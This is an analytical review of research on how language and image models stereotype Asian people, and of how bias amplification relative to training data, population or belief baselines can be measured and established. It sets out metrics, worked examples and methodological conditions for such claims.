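Users often ask for stories without specifying the characters' ethnicity, which leaves the model to choose who appears and in what role. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 500,000 very short stories from five 2023 models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts asked about American life at school, at work and in relationships, without mentioning race. The researchers inferred the characters' race from their first names, using Florida voter records to estimate the probability that a person with a given name belongs to each racial group.

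When the characters had equal roles, between 71% and 84% of them were White, depending on the model and the setting, compared with about 59% of the US population. Every minority group was underrepresented. The size of the shortfall for Asian people is uncertain, because the make-up of the voter records differed from the census by up to 4.6 percentage points. Asian people make up only about 6% of the country, so an error of even half that size would be large relative to their share.

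In other prompts, one character had power over another, as when a star student tutors a struggling one. Shieh and colleagues divided how often a group appeared in the weaker role by how often it appeared in the stronger one. A ratio above 1 means the group was mostly in the weaker role. For Asian women, the ratio was 173 in ChatGPT 4's school stories and 352 in Claude 2.0's work stories. Across all five models' work stories, the weaker character was named Priya 490 times and the stronger one never was.

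Ratios this large are less precise than they look. When a name never appears in the stronger role, the ratio depends on the small number that researchers substitute for zero. Asian names were also rare. Hiroshi, the most common Asian man's name, was given to a struggling student 36 times and never to a star student in tens of thousands of school stories. The direction of the bias is still clear for most names, although Priya was more often the star than the struggling student in the school stories, entirely because of PaLM 2.

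The stories also contain the perpetual foreigner stereotype. In one by PaLM 2, an American software developer called John mentors Priya, a new employee from India, and helps her adjust to the American way of working. Shieh and colleagues found this pattern in many stories about Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern characters, but the study's prompts encouraged it. The one for John and Priya's story asked for "an American software developer who mentors a new employee", which calls only one character American and could easily lead a model to make the other a foreigner for contrast. The prompts didn't specify the foreigners' countries, so those still came from the models, but a fairer test would call both characters American or neither.

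*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) has since repeated the exercise on a much larger scale with recent models, generating about 650,000 stories with 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as a low income or an origin in southern Asia, and placed the character in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview or a family dinner. Three models, two of which had also written some of the stories, then recorded the character's remaining attributes from each story, including education, job, religion and immigration status. The researchers kept a link between two attributes if it was statistically significant and the two appeared together at least twice as often as chance would predict.

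The study found 1,580 such links, and 247 people in Britain judged which ones reinforced harmful stereotypes. About 15% counted as harmful. Every model produced at least 20 harmful links, and newer, more capable models did no better than weaker ones. A quarter of the harmful links appeared in at least half of the models.

That last figure does not mean that models share a quarter of their anti-Asian stereotypes. All 23 models produced harmful links that have nothing to do with Asian people, such as those between manual work and little schooling and between being non-binary and working in the arts. Only a few of the 50 links that people rated most harmful involve an Asian region or a mainly Asian religion. They include one between South-East Asian origin and little schooling and one between being Hindu and little schooling, each produced by only one model.

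Le Jeune and colleagues think the shared links probably come from similar pretraining data and post-training methods. That is plausible, but they did not examine any model's training text, and neither did Huang, Törnberg or the *Laissez-Faire Harms* team. These studies show that released models stereotype Asian people, but they can't show that the models learned this from the web.

### What the label "Asian" hides

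*StereoTales* recorded where characters came from instead of using one Asian category, and its results differ greatly by region. In its comparison of English with other languages, the models produced 66 harmful links involving South Asia and 10 involving East Asia, which were too few to test. These totals count a link once for each model and language in which it appeared. English prompts produced significantly more harmful links about South Asians than prompts in the comparison languages did, including one with asexuality, while Hindi prompts produced fewer. Chinese prompts produced more harmful links about South-East Asians. An English-only test with a single "Asian" category would miss these differences between regions and languages.

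The low count for East Asia does not show that models treat East Asian people fairly. The study recorded characters' income, education and family life but not their personality, so it could not detect the quiet, unsociable portrayal that Törnberg's results suggest. Only 3% of the British raters were Asian, and people may not rate a link between a group and success as harmful. East Asian characters made up only 2.5% of those in the English stories whose origin was clear, and the prompts had probably asked for about half of them. Models labelled a quarter or more of all jobs Asian when Huang asked for an ethnicity, but they may rarely make a character East Asian when nobody asks for one. Because the study recorded origin and not ethnicity, a Korean American born in Ohio could count as North American.

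When a prompt does say "Asian American", the model's answer may reflect only some Asian Americans. In *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs*, Balasuriya Mudiyanselage, Jayprakash and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 for the most important health issues facing each of 21 Asian groups and Asian Americans in general, and collected 1,000 answers for each. They ranked the conditions by how often they came up and compared each group's ranking with the general one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

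| Group | Similarity to the "Asian American" ranking (tau) |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.77 |
| Taiwanese | 0.77 |
| Japanese | 0.74 |
| Korean | 0.64 |
| Filipino | 0.44 |
| Burmese | 0.37 |
| Sri Lankan | 0.30 |
| Indian | 0.22 |

GPT-3.5's answers can reasonably differ between the groups, because their health differs. About 13% of Indian and Pakistani Americans have type 2 diabetes, for example, compared with about 4% of Chinese Americans. The problem is that GPT-3.5's general answer mostly reflected East Asian groups. Group size can't explain this, since Indian and Filipino Americans are among the largest Asian groups in the United States. On other measures in the study, the Indian answers were closer to the general ones, but the Filipino, Burmese and Sri Lankan answers differed greatly from them on most.

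The same default could affect nearly every result about "Asian" people. Törnberg selected Asian names partly by their similarity to phrases such as "East Asian given names", so the profile of intelligence without confidence may be mainly an East Asian one. Huang counted "Chinese" as an Asian answer, so the results can't show whether the models' associations were with Chinese engineers or Filipino nurses. A model that treats Asian Americans as prosperous and well educated will be wrong about some groups far more often than others. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues cite survey figures in which 74% of Indian Americans aged 25 and over have at least a bachelor's degree, against 15% of Cambodian Americans. In 2019, median household income was $123,700 for Indian Americans and $44,400 for Burmese Americans.

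## What amplification means and how it differs from reproduction

Released models stereotype Asian people, but whether they amplify those stereotypes depends on what researchers compare the models with (the baseline). A model reproduces an association if the association is as strong in the model as in the baseline, apart from sampling error. The model amplifies the association if it points the same way as in the baseline and is stronger, and dampens it if it is weaker.

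Strictly, amplification means exceeding the bias in the training text, but researchers also use the real population, people's beliefs or an earlier model as the baseline. A model can exceed one baseline and match or fall below another, so "the model amplifies stereotypes" means little until we know which baseline was used.

### Four baselines

Whether a model amplifies or dampens a bias can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) tested FitBERT, a version of BERT, by comparing its choice of "he" or "she" in sentences about each occupation with several baselines. A positive score means FitBERT linked occupations to gender more strongly than the baseline did.

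| Baseline | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | +13.7 |
| English Wikipedia | +3.7 |
| US labour statistics | −12.5 |

All three scores come from the same answers, which look mild when compared with the real workforce. The top score compares them with equal shares, which are an ideal, so it measures FitBERT's bias rather than amplification. Wikipedia is the closest thing here to a training-text baseline, but it supplied only part of BERT's training text, and the range within the Wikipedia score's margin of error (±3.1 points) almost includes zero.

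The opposite gap can also occur, when media are more stereotyped than the world. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although US Census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. A model that copied those media perfectly would exaggerate the age gap relative to the population without amplifying its sources.

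A population baseline can include what people think as well as what they do. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real survey answers with answers from models playing the respondents. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the models' answers. This is strong evidence that the models exaggerated the link between politics and these attitudes relative to real people. However, the exaggeration may already have been in their training text, since people who write about politics online often describe their opponents as all alike.

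Amplification can be measured against people's beliefs about a group or against the facts about it. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four models ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They compared the models' choices with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, and with US employment figures. For "he", the choices had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the employment figures. For "she", the values were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. The choices therefore matched beliefs somewhat better than facts, as one would expect of systems trained on what people write. But tau can't show exaggeration, because it compares only the order of the jobs. A model that kept the order and doubled every gap between jobs would still score 1. Kotek and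 colleagues found exaggeration by looking at the choices themselves, where the models matched women with stereotypically female jobs more often than either baseline predicted.

If the baseline is an earlier model, amplification means that bias has increased from one model to the next. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained a small model on human-written text and then on text that a model had generated. On pairs of sentences about gender, its preference for the more stereotyped sentence rose from 57.8% to 61.3%, where 50% would mean no preference. But a model that is more biased than its predecessor can still be less biased than the text both learned from.

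To test directly whether a model makes stereotypes stronger, its output has to be compared with its training text. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) explain in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that a comparison with training data shows whether a model reflects its data. A comparison with the real world shows how well the data and the model together reflect reality, so it can't separate the model's effect from the data's. Better training text should solve the problem if the model only copies a stereotype that the web exaggerates, but it may not be enough if the model exaggerates the stereotype further.

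Researchers often merge these baselines. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) states that effects in models' output are typically exaggerated relative to "the training data and the humans who produced it". Comparing output with the training data can give a different result from comparing it with people, because people don't write down everything they believe and a few people write most of what is online.

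### Huang's occupation labels

Huang's job experiment shows how much this choice matters. The models' Asian share of 25–40% is between 2.5 and 8 times the population share that Huang used.

However, since the prompt asked for an average person's guess, people's beliefs are the more natural baseline. In January 2022, the polling company YouGov asked Americans to guess what percentage of US adults belong to various groups. Respondents guessed that 29% were Asian American, when the true figure was 6%. Their guess falls within the range of answers from Huang's models, so by this baseline the models may not have exaggerated.

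The 29% doesn't show a special belief about Asian people, either. Americans also guessed that 34% of adults are left-handed, when the real figure is 10–12%. YouGov attributes this to people moving their guess towards the middle of the scale when they are unsure of a percentage, which inflates estimates of every small group.

Neither comparison is quite fair, because each compares a share of jobs with a share of people. If every occupation were 10% Asian, someone who knew this and named the most likely ethnicity for each job would never say "Asian". A better test would be to ask a sample of people Huang's question about all 600 jobs. Even then, their answers might overstate how prejudiced the average person is. As *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, people's beliefs about what others believe tend to make groups seem more uniform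 than they are.

Without a comparison with the training text, the job labels can't tell us whether the models strengthened an association or copied it.

### Three invented models

An example with invented numbers illustrates the missing comparison. In the example corpus, 30% of engineers with a stated ethnicity are Asian, compared with 15% of all people with a stated ethnicity and occupation. Asian people are therefore overrepresented among engineers in this text.

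An odds ratio measures the strength of that association. The odds that an engineer is Asian are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The odds across all occupations are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.43. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

Now suppose three models learned from this corpus and wrote many short passages about people at work.

| | Asian share of engineers | Asian share across all occupations | Odds ratio |
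|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 30% | 15% | 2.43 |
| Model A | 30% | 15% | 2.43 |
| Model B | 45% | 15% | 4.64 |
| Model C | 45% | 26% | 2.33 |

Model A reproduces the association between being Asian and being an engineer, while model B amplifies it. In model B's output, Asian people appear as often overall as in the corpus, but more of them are engineers. Model C makes as many engineers Asian as model B does, but it also puts more Asian people in every other kind of job, so the association is no stronger than in the corpus, and the odds ratio is slightly lower.

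A study of engineers alone could not distinguish model B from model C, but the two would need different remedies. Model B has a stronger stereotype, while model C's characters are a different mix of people, perhaps because its developer trained it to make them more diverse.

### How researchers measure amplification

The most influential measure comes from work on image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied models that label what people in photographs are doing and whether they are men or women. Their bias score is

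*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / Σ *c*(*o*, *g′*)

Here *o* is an activity, *g* is a group, and *c*(*o*, *g*) is how often the two appear together. The sum runs over all the groups *g′*, so *b* is the group's share of the activity. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, women have a 66% share of cooking in the training data and 84% in the model's predictions, an amplification of 18 points. To calculate the average, they added up the changes in share for only the pairs in which the group's training share exceeded 1/|*G*|, where |*G*| is the number of groups, and divided by the number of activities. The average for activities was 5.0 points.

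Seshadri and colleagues adapted this for an image generator:

*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

In this formula, *G* is the percentage of generated images for an occupation that show women, and *T* is the percentage in the training images. Both terms measure distance from parity, an even split between women and men. If 25% of the engineers in training are women and 10% in the output, then *A* = 40 − 25 = 15 points of amplification. (Part of such a gap can come from prompts that don't resemble the training text.)

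Distance from parity works for two groups of about equal size, but it fails when one group is a minority. For model B, *G* is 45 and *T* is 30, so *A* = 5 − 20 = −15. The negative score indicates dampening because 45% is closer to half than 30% is, even though model B is the only model that strengthened the stereotype.

The threshold that Zhao and colleagues used has a related problem. If researchers divide people into Asian and non-Asian, the threshold is 50%, so only the non-Asian share of engineers counts. That share falls from 70% to 55% in model B, which gives a score of −15. With six ethnic groups, the threshold drops to about 17%, and the rise in the Asian share from 30% to 45% counts as +15. The result can therefore change just because researchers used more categories.

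Wang and Russakovsky identified three faults in the 2017 measure and built another to correct them. One fault is that it leaves out groups below the threshold. If a corpus rarely described an Asian person as an actor, and a model trained on it almost never did, the measure would not count the drop.

The measure also ignores how common each group is overall. In one of the photo collections that Zhao and colleagues used, men make up about 71% of the people but appear in only 56% of the pictures of ovens. Ovens are therefore associated with women, but the 2017 measure treats them as male because 56% is more than half. The trained model overpredicted women next to ovens, and the measure scored this as −10 points.

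The measure also fails to distinguish errors in predicting gender from errors in predicting objects. Men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model had predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men, but had predicted "man" too often in pictures with keyboards. When they adjusted the model to predict men only as often as they really appeared, its average amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Nearly all the apparent amplification on that collection had come from the model's general tendency to predict men too often.

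Their directional measure therefore has two versions. *A* = 1 means a person belongs to the group, *T* = 1 means the person has the occupation (or the picture contains the object), and a hat marks a model's prediction. *P*(*T* = 1 | *A* = 1) is the probability that a member of the group has the occupation.

- Group to occupation: Δ = *P*(*T̂* = 1 | *A* = 1) − *P*(*T* = 1 | *A* = 1)
- Occupation to group: Δ = *P*(*Â* = 1 | *T* = 1) − *P*(*A* = 1 | *T* = 1)

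The measure then accounts for the direction of the original association. It sets *y* = 1 if the group and the occupation appear together in the training data more often than chance predicts, that is, if *P*(*A* = 1, *T* = 1) > *P*(*A* = 1) × *P*(*T* = 1). Otherwise, it sets *y* = 0. The score for each pair is *y*Δ + (1 − *y*)(−Δ), so a positive score always means that the pair's association moved further in its original direction. The final score is the average over all pairs of groups and occupations.

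For text, "occupation to group" corresponds to prompting a model for a character who is an engineer and recording the character's ethnicity. "Group to occupation" corresponds to prompting for an Asian character and recording the character's job. Suppose engineers make up 10% of people in the corpus and in each model's passages. If 15% of people in the corpus are Asian and 3% are Asian engineers, then 20% of the Asian people in the corpus are engineers. The same calculation gives 30% for model B and about 17% for model C.

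| Measure (percentage points) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from parity | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Directional, occupation to group | 0 | +15 | +15 |
| Directional, group to occupation | 0 | +10 | −3 |

Only the "group to occupation" direction separates models B and C, as the odds ratio did. It is also the relevant direction when a system evaluates a person whose background is part of its input. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies it to software that grades English learners' answers, subtracting the gap between groups in the labelled data from the gap in the software's predictions.

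Some researchers compare a model's whole mix of people with a reference mix. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares the demographics that four models generate with US population statistics. A standard way to put one number on such a gap is the total variation distance:

*TV*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

*P*(*x*) is the share of group *x* in the model's output, *Q*(*x*) is its share in the reference, and the sum runs over all groups. The distance is the smallest fraction of people whose group would have to change to make the two mixes identical. If the engineers in the corpus are 30% Asian, 50% White and 20% other, and those in model B's output are 45%, 40% and 15%, the distance is ½ × (15 + 10 + 5) = 15 points. But a model whose engineers were 15% Asian, 60% White and 25% other would also score 15 points, even though it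 had removed the association with Asian people. Total variation distance therefore measures how far a model departs from the training text, but not whether it amplifies or dampens the association.

Averages can hide amplification too. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, trained a model on altered pictures of digits in which one association grew by 0.61 and another shrank by 0.60, and the 2017 measure was about zero. They proposed averaging the sizes of the changes regardless of sign. This stops increases and decreases from cancelling out, but Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, point out that it also makes dampening look like amplification. For stereotypes of Asian people, it is safer to report each association separately, since a model could easily exaggerate "good at maths" and tone down "foreign".

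Tokas and colleagues also argue for measuring relative change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in points is the same whether a model raises a bias from 0 to 0.05 or from 0.90 to 0.95, but the first change creates a new bias and the second barely alters an existing one. The odds ratio is also a relative measure, and for rare associations it can make a change in very few passages look dramatic. A study should therefore report it alongside the plain percentages.

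### Hard cases

A language model can amplify a positive stereotype as well as a hostile one. *Name of Thrones* (2025) had a language model predict students' academic competence, earnings and leadership potential from their names, and found that it tended to rank East Asian students highest. The model has amplified the model minority stereotype if it favours East Asian students more than comparable training text does, and has reproduced the stereotype if it favours them to the same degree. We can't determine which happened from the ranking alone.

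Researchers disagree about how to treat associations that change direction. If women are 25% of an occupation in the training data and 75% in the output, both figures are 25 points from parity, so a measure based on distance from parity shows no amplification. Seshadri and colleagues leave such occupations out. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) counts only changes of direction as amplification. It examined a BERT model further trained on hospital notes and found 32 significant differences in how the model treated groups of patients, 21 of which pointed the opposite way from the notes.

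Some of these look more like dampening that went too far. The notes use "refused" about twice as often for Black patients as for White ones, yet the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Others look like new biases. "Agitated" never appears in the notes on Asian patients that Soetan counted, but the model gave it a slightly higher probability for Asian men than for White men, a difference that only just reached significance.

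Under Soetan's rule, if the notes linked a word to Asian patients and the model tripled the link, this would count as a reflection of the data because the direction stayed the same. BERT had also learned from other text before it saw any hospital notes and might have brought the associations with it, so the reversals do not show that the model generated the biases itself, which is what Soetan concludes. It is clearer to call a change of direction a reversal and report it separately. For example, if the corpus has an odds ratio of 2, a model at 1.3 has dampened the association and a model at 0.7 has reversed it.

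A model can look less biased or more biased than its training text depending on whether refusals are counted. Suppose a model declines to give an ethnicity for 90 of 100 engineers and makes six of the other ten Asian. If we count the refusals, 6% of its engineers are Asian, far below the corpus's 30%, but the figure rises to 60% if we leave them out, as Huang did.

The 6% measures how often a user would see the association, and the 60% measures how strong it is when the model does answer. But a model may answer only the questions where the stereotype seems safest, so the 60% might not hold for the questions it refuses. A study should report both figures and the refusal rate.

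### Strength and reach

People also use "amplify" to mean that a stereotype reaches more people, as Huang sometimes does. Kotek and colleagues use a similar sense when they argue that a model "accurately reflecting current facts based in bias" contributes to amplification. By the definition used here, such a model has not amplified its baseline, but it may still help keep society unequal.

A stereotype's strength and reach can vary independently. Model B has the stronger stereotype, but nobody sees it unless people use the model. Model A only reproduces what is in its corpus, but if a million people ask it for a story about an engineer and it always gives an ethnicity, about 300,000 of them will read about an Asian engineer. Another million users would double the number of readers and leave model A's odds ratio at 2.43. The premise about public sentiment covers whether these stories change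 anyone's attitudes.

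## What a study must show to establish amplification

A simple comparison between a model and its training data can find amplification where there is very little, so whether a claim of amplification is right depends on how researchers made the comparison. Even so, researchers often treat amplification as settled. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) calls it one of the best established phenomena in research on bias, but the three works it cites are about models that classify or caption images. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* gives amplification as one reason why cleaner training data probably won't be enough.

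### An image generator that seemed to amplify

The clearest example concerns women and men in pictures rather than Asian people in text. Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts, was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, so researchers can inspect its training data. Seshadri and colleagues chose 62 occupations. For each one, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and drew 500 random training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. They then used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to label the people in both sets as women or men. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 points further from an even split than the training images, which looks like strong amplification.

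But the prompts never stated a person's gender, while on average 59.5% of the captions did. Captions were also more likely to state a person's gender when it was unusual for the job. They identified 68% of female mechanics as women, but only 30% of male mechanics as men.

The team therefore repeated the comparison with training images whose captions were more like the prompts. In one version, they left out captions with gender words. In another, they kept the 500 captions that software scored as most similar to each prompt. The second version also removed other mismatches. Random captions containing "president" included the heads of a cricket board and a local business association, while Stable Diffusion generated images of national leaders. The most similar captions were also mostly about national leaders.

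| Training images used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Random captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions closest to the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 |

The last figure combines prompts with very different results. Amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", too little to distinguish from zero, but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Small changes in wording could also change which gender was more common. Portraits of an attorney usually showed a man, while images of an attorney "at work" usually showed a woman.

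Finally, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification, because many of the captions stated a gender and Stable Diffusion nearly always drew the one they stated. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, about a sixth of the original 12.57. Both figures were significantly above zero, so a little amplification remained. The true figure may be somewhat higher than 2.05, since a model can partly memorize the image that came with a caption. Seshadri and colleagues treat this test as a lower bound.

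Captions can make a model appear to amplify a bias that it only copies. Suppose a collection contains 80 male and 20 female mechanics, and captions state their gender at the rates above. That leaves 56 men and about six women whose captions say only "mechanic". Women are 20% of all the mechanics but only 10% of this group. A model that copied the collection perfectly would draw a woman 10% of the time when the prompt said "mechanic", and comparing its output with the whole collection would show 10 points of apparent amplification.

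Users write short prompts too, so they do see fewer female mechanics than the training images contain, and that may matter more to them than where the gap comes from. But the remedy depends on the cause. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use, which should help if the gap comes from how people write captions, but would help much less if the model exaggerated what it learned.

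### Why "Asian American engineer" is a misleading count

Writers tend to state a characteristic when readers would not assume it. Linguists call this markedness, and it affects race as well as gender. Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, noticed that Wikipedia put Barack Obama in the category "African American United States senators" but George W. Bush in "Governors of Texas", which doesn't mention that he is white. They estimated that 90% of the biographies they collected of Americans with no racial label were about white people.

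Models learn to leave race unstated more often for white people than for others. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested whether CLIP matched a white face better with "a photo of a person" or "a photo of a white person". The plain description matched better for 33% to 54% of white faces, depending on the photo collection. In two of the three collections, it did so much less often for Asian and Black faces. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a similar finding by Wolfe and Caliskan that CLIP tends to reserve the word "person", with no other label, for white and male faces.

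Uneven mentions of ethnicity in text can badly distort a comparison. Suppose a corpus mentions 100 Asian engineers and 900 white ones, and writers state the ethnicity of 30% of the Asian engineers but only 2% of the white ones.

| Engineers counted | Asian share |
|---|---|
| All engineers | 10% |
| Those whose ethnicity the writer states | 63% |
| Those whose ethnicity the writer leaves out | 7% |

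Suppose a researcher asks a model to assign an ethnicity to every engineer, and it makes 30% of them Asian. The model has tripled the association or halved it, depending on which row the researcher uses as the baseline. Huang's job question has this problem, because writers rarely state a worker's ethnicity and the training text probably contains few comparable passages.

Amplification is harder to study in text than in pictures. A photograph usually shows whether a mechanic is a woman even if the caption doesn't mention it, but a sentence about "the engineer" may contain no clue to the engineer's ethnicity. Researchers can guess ethnicity from names, but this misses many Asian Americans. It is easier to start with the group and look for the trait, by comparing how the corpus describes people after "a Korean American woman" with what the model writes after the same words. Both sets of text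 then state the ethnicity, which removes any difference in how often they mention it.

Even then, the passages may differ in subject, because writers tend to mention race when it is relevant. In The Pile, Gao and colleagues found that "unarmed" was the descriptive word most strongly associated with phrases like "black man", presumably because of news reports about police shootings. A prompt for a short story about a Black man is a poor match for such reports.

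Field and colleagues show that matching can reverse a result. Wikipedia biographies of Asian Americans averaged 737.5 words, significantly more than the 711.4 words for Americans with no racial label. The team then paired 3,473 of these biographies with those of people who shared as many Wikipedia categories as possible, such as occupation, giving rare categories more weight. Among these pairs, the biographies of Asian Americans were significantly shorter, averaging 792.3 words against 854.1. The first comparison did not separate how editors write about Asian Americans from which Asian Americans have a page.

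### Common words, biased scorers and chance

Studies can also go wrong after choosing suitable passages. Many use benchmarks such as StereoSet, which gives a model a sentence about a group with one word missing and compares the probabilities of a stereotyped word and its opposite. A model counts as biased if the stereotyped word is more probable in over half of the sentences.

A model may favour "lazy" over "diligent" just because "lazy" is a more common word. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, tested for this by replacing the group in each of StereoSet's race items with ten others picked at random. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, favoured the stereotyped word in 61% of the original items and 58% of the altered ones. Its average preference, measured as a difference in log-probabilities, fell from 0.37 to 0.28, so about three-quarters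 of the apparent bias remained when the group was changed.

Word frequency explains part of this. For the race items, the model's preference correlated at 0.36 with how much more common the stereotyped word was in Google's collection of scanned books. Some StereoSet items are also not stereotypes, such as one about Norway's cold climate. Still, the original groups scored significantly higher than the random ones, so some bias remained after the correction.

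To solve the problem, a study that compares two groups must also compare two traits. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are average log-probabilities per token, so higher (less negative) means more likely.

| Ending of the sentence | "Boys…" | "Girls…" | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
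| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

The model finds both endings more likely after "Girls", so a test that used only the top row would suggest that it associates girls with being better at maths, and a test that used only the bottom row would suggest the opposite. Subtracting the bottom difference from the top one gives +0.15, a slight association between boys and being good at maths. Across nine models or model versions and four languages, Stepanova and colleagues found such contradictions for 17–30% of stereotypes.

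Apart from the adjustment for length, this double difference is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so researchers can calculate the same quantity from counts in the training text and compare the two values directly.

The wording of test items is another source of error. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, reworded English items, mostly by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and gave both versions to ten models. The correlation between an item's scores before and after rewording was only 0.48. Kumar also added shifts of known size to the results and counted how often the statistical test detected them. With about 360 items, the test detected a shift of 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale only 19% of the time. Detecting such a shift reliably would take about 850 items.

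The tool that scores the text may be biased as well. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) cites a study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad that found systematic race and gender bias across more than 200 sentiment systems. A tool that scores sentences lower whenever they mention an Asian person will make any text about Asian people look more hostile than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same tool on the corpus and the model's output, since the errors partly cancel when the two scores are compared.

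Classification errors cancel fully in a comparison of the corpus and the model's output only if the classifier makes the same errors on both. Suppose 30% of engineers are Asian in both, and a classifier sorts people into Asian and non-Asian. If it is right 90% of the time on messy web text and 99% of the time on the model's tidier prose, the measured share will be 34% for the corpus and about 30% for the output. The model will appear to have weakened the association when it has reproduced it exactly. A study therefore needs people to check samples of the classifier's labels from both the corpus and the output.

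Human labels are imperfect too. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had two people label the apparent race of people in 648 images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the labelers scored 0.654 with each other and an average of 0.638 with a classifier. They often disagreed about whether someone was East Asian or South-East Asian.

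Chance also affects training. A model's weights start as random numbers, and developers shuffle the training text, so two models with the same design and corpus will differ slightly. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the text, and Kumar cites earlier work in which diagnostic test results changed with the seed. If one training run produces a model slightly more stereotyped than its corpus, another might produce one slightly less stereotyped than the corpus.

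### From correlation to cause

A study that avoids all these errors may find that models are most stereotyped where their training data is most stereotyped. Girrbach and colleagues found this for gender. They labelled nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a smaller version of the LAION collection, and counted how often women and men appeared with different categories of words in the captions. A linear fit based on these counts accounted for 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models.

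That is good evidence of a link between data and models, but it doesn't show whether models amplify bias. If a model doubled every bias in its data, a straight line would still fit perfectly, and the doubling would appear only in the line's slope.

The fit also does not show that the counts cause the bias. Images of builders and nurses differ in clothing, setting and caption wording as well as in how many women they show, and a model could learn from any of these. To isolate one cause, researchers need to change it and keep everything else the same.

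Biderman and colleagues did this with pronouns. Their Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights and were trained on The Pile, either in its original form or with near-duplicates removed. The team published the exact order of the training text and 154 copies of each model saved at different points in training. They took copies of four models saved when 7% of training remained and repeated the rest of the training with the same text in the same order, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, they also did this for the last 21%.

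In this version of the WinoBias test, a model reads sentences about people in two different jobs and chooses whether "him" or "her" can replace one of them. The retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers at every size. The largest, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. Scores on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of more and less stereotyped sentences, also fell at every size, though they fluctuated a lot during training. The retrained models did only slightly worse on a general language test.

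Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the pronouns in the text influence a model's gender bias. It is weaker evidence about stereotypes of particular jobs. The edit made feminine pronouns more common everywhere, so the models may just have become more likely to answer "her". If half the jobs in the test are stereotypically female, a model that always answered "her" would get the same score as an unbiased one.

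The reversal in the largest model is also hard to interpret. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) found that further training on only the swapped sentences could overcorrect BERT, sometimes reversing its correlation between gender and profession. Training from scratch on both the original and the swapped sentences had a milder effect. A reversal after a one-sided edit is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the model had learned the original stereotype.

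The experiment also did not test whether Pythia amplifies associations in its training text. To test that, Biderman and colleagues would have had to measure the association in the text before and after the edit and compare it with the association in the models. They do suggest using such edits to study amplification.

### Conditions for a claim of amplification

A study that claims a language model amplifies a stereotype of Asian people should meet these conditions:

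1. It specifies one association and one group, such as "quiet" and "Korean American", and compares the model with the text it learned from.
2. The training passages and the prompts are alike in genre and subject, and in whether they state the person's ethnicity.
3. It measures the trait against its opposite, for the Asian group and for comparison groups, so that common words don't pass for stereotypes.
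4. It scores the corpus and the model's output with the same tool, and people check the tool's errors on both.
5. It tests the base model before post-training, and samples words at the probabilities the model gives them. Many chatbots sharpen these probabilities, which makes likely words even likelier.
6. It uses many passages and several training runs, and the gap between model and corpus is larger than the margin of error.
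7. To claim that the text caused the association, it edits the text and shows that the model changes accordingly.

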